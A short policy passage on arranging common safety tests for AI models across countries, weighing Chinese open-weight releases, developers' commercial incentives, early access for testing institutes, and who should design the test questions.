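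Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Anyone with suitable computers can run these models, so testers can include them in a common test without the developers' consent. Testers can also keep the test questions on their own machines and train the models further, both of which are hard to arrange when the weights are unpublished.

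Testing institutes can download an open-weight model once it is released, but so can people who want to misuse it. To test the model before release, the institutes need the developer's cooperation. A developer willing to take part could give an institute the model a few weeks early, much as closed developers do now.

A developer's reasons for accepting a common test would depend on its customers. A developer that gives its model away may lose little if a foreign government refuses to use it. But companies that host the model or build products on it could lose sales, and a bank or hospital could require test results from them, wherever the model was developed. Applying the same rule to every model would also partly address American developers' fear that a test would delay them while Chinese rivals took their customers.

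Chinese companies would have reason to be cautious about a test from a standards body founded by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because their competitors would have designed it and they might not be able to inspect the questions. They might more readily accept a test designed by institutes from several countries, including China. Such a test would be easier to arrange for programming or reliability than for biological weapons, where governments may be unwilling to show one another the questions.
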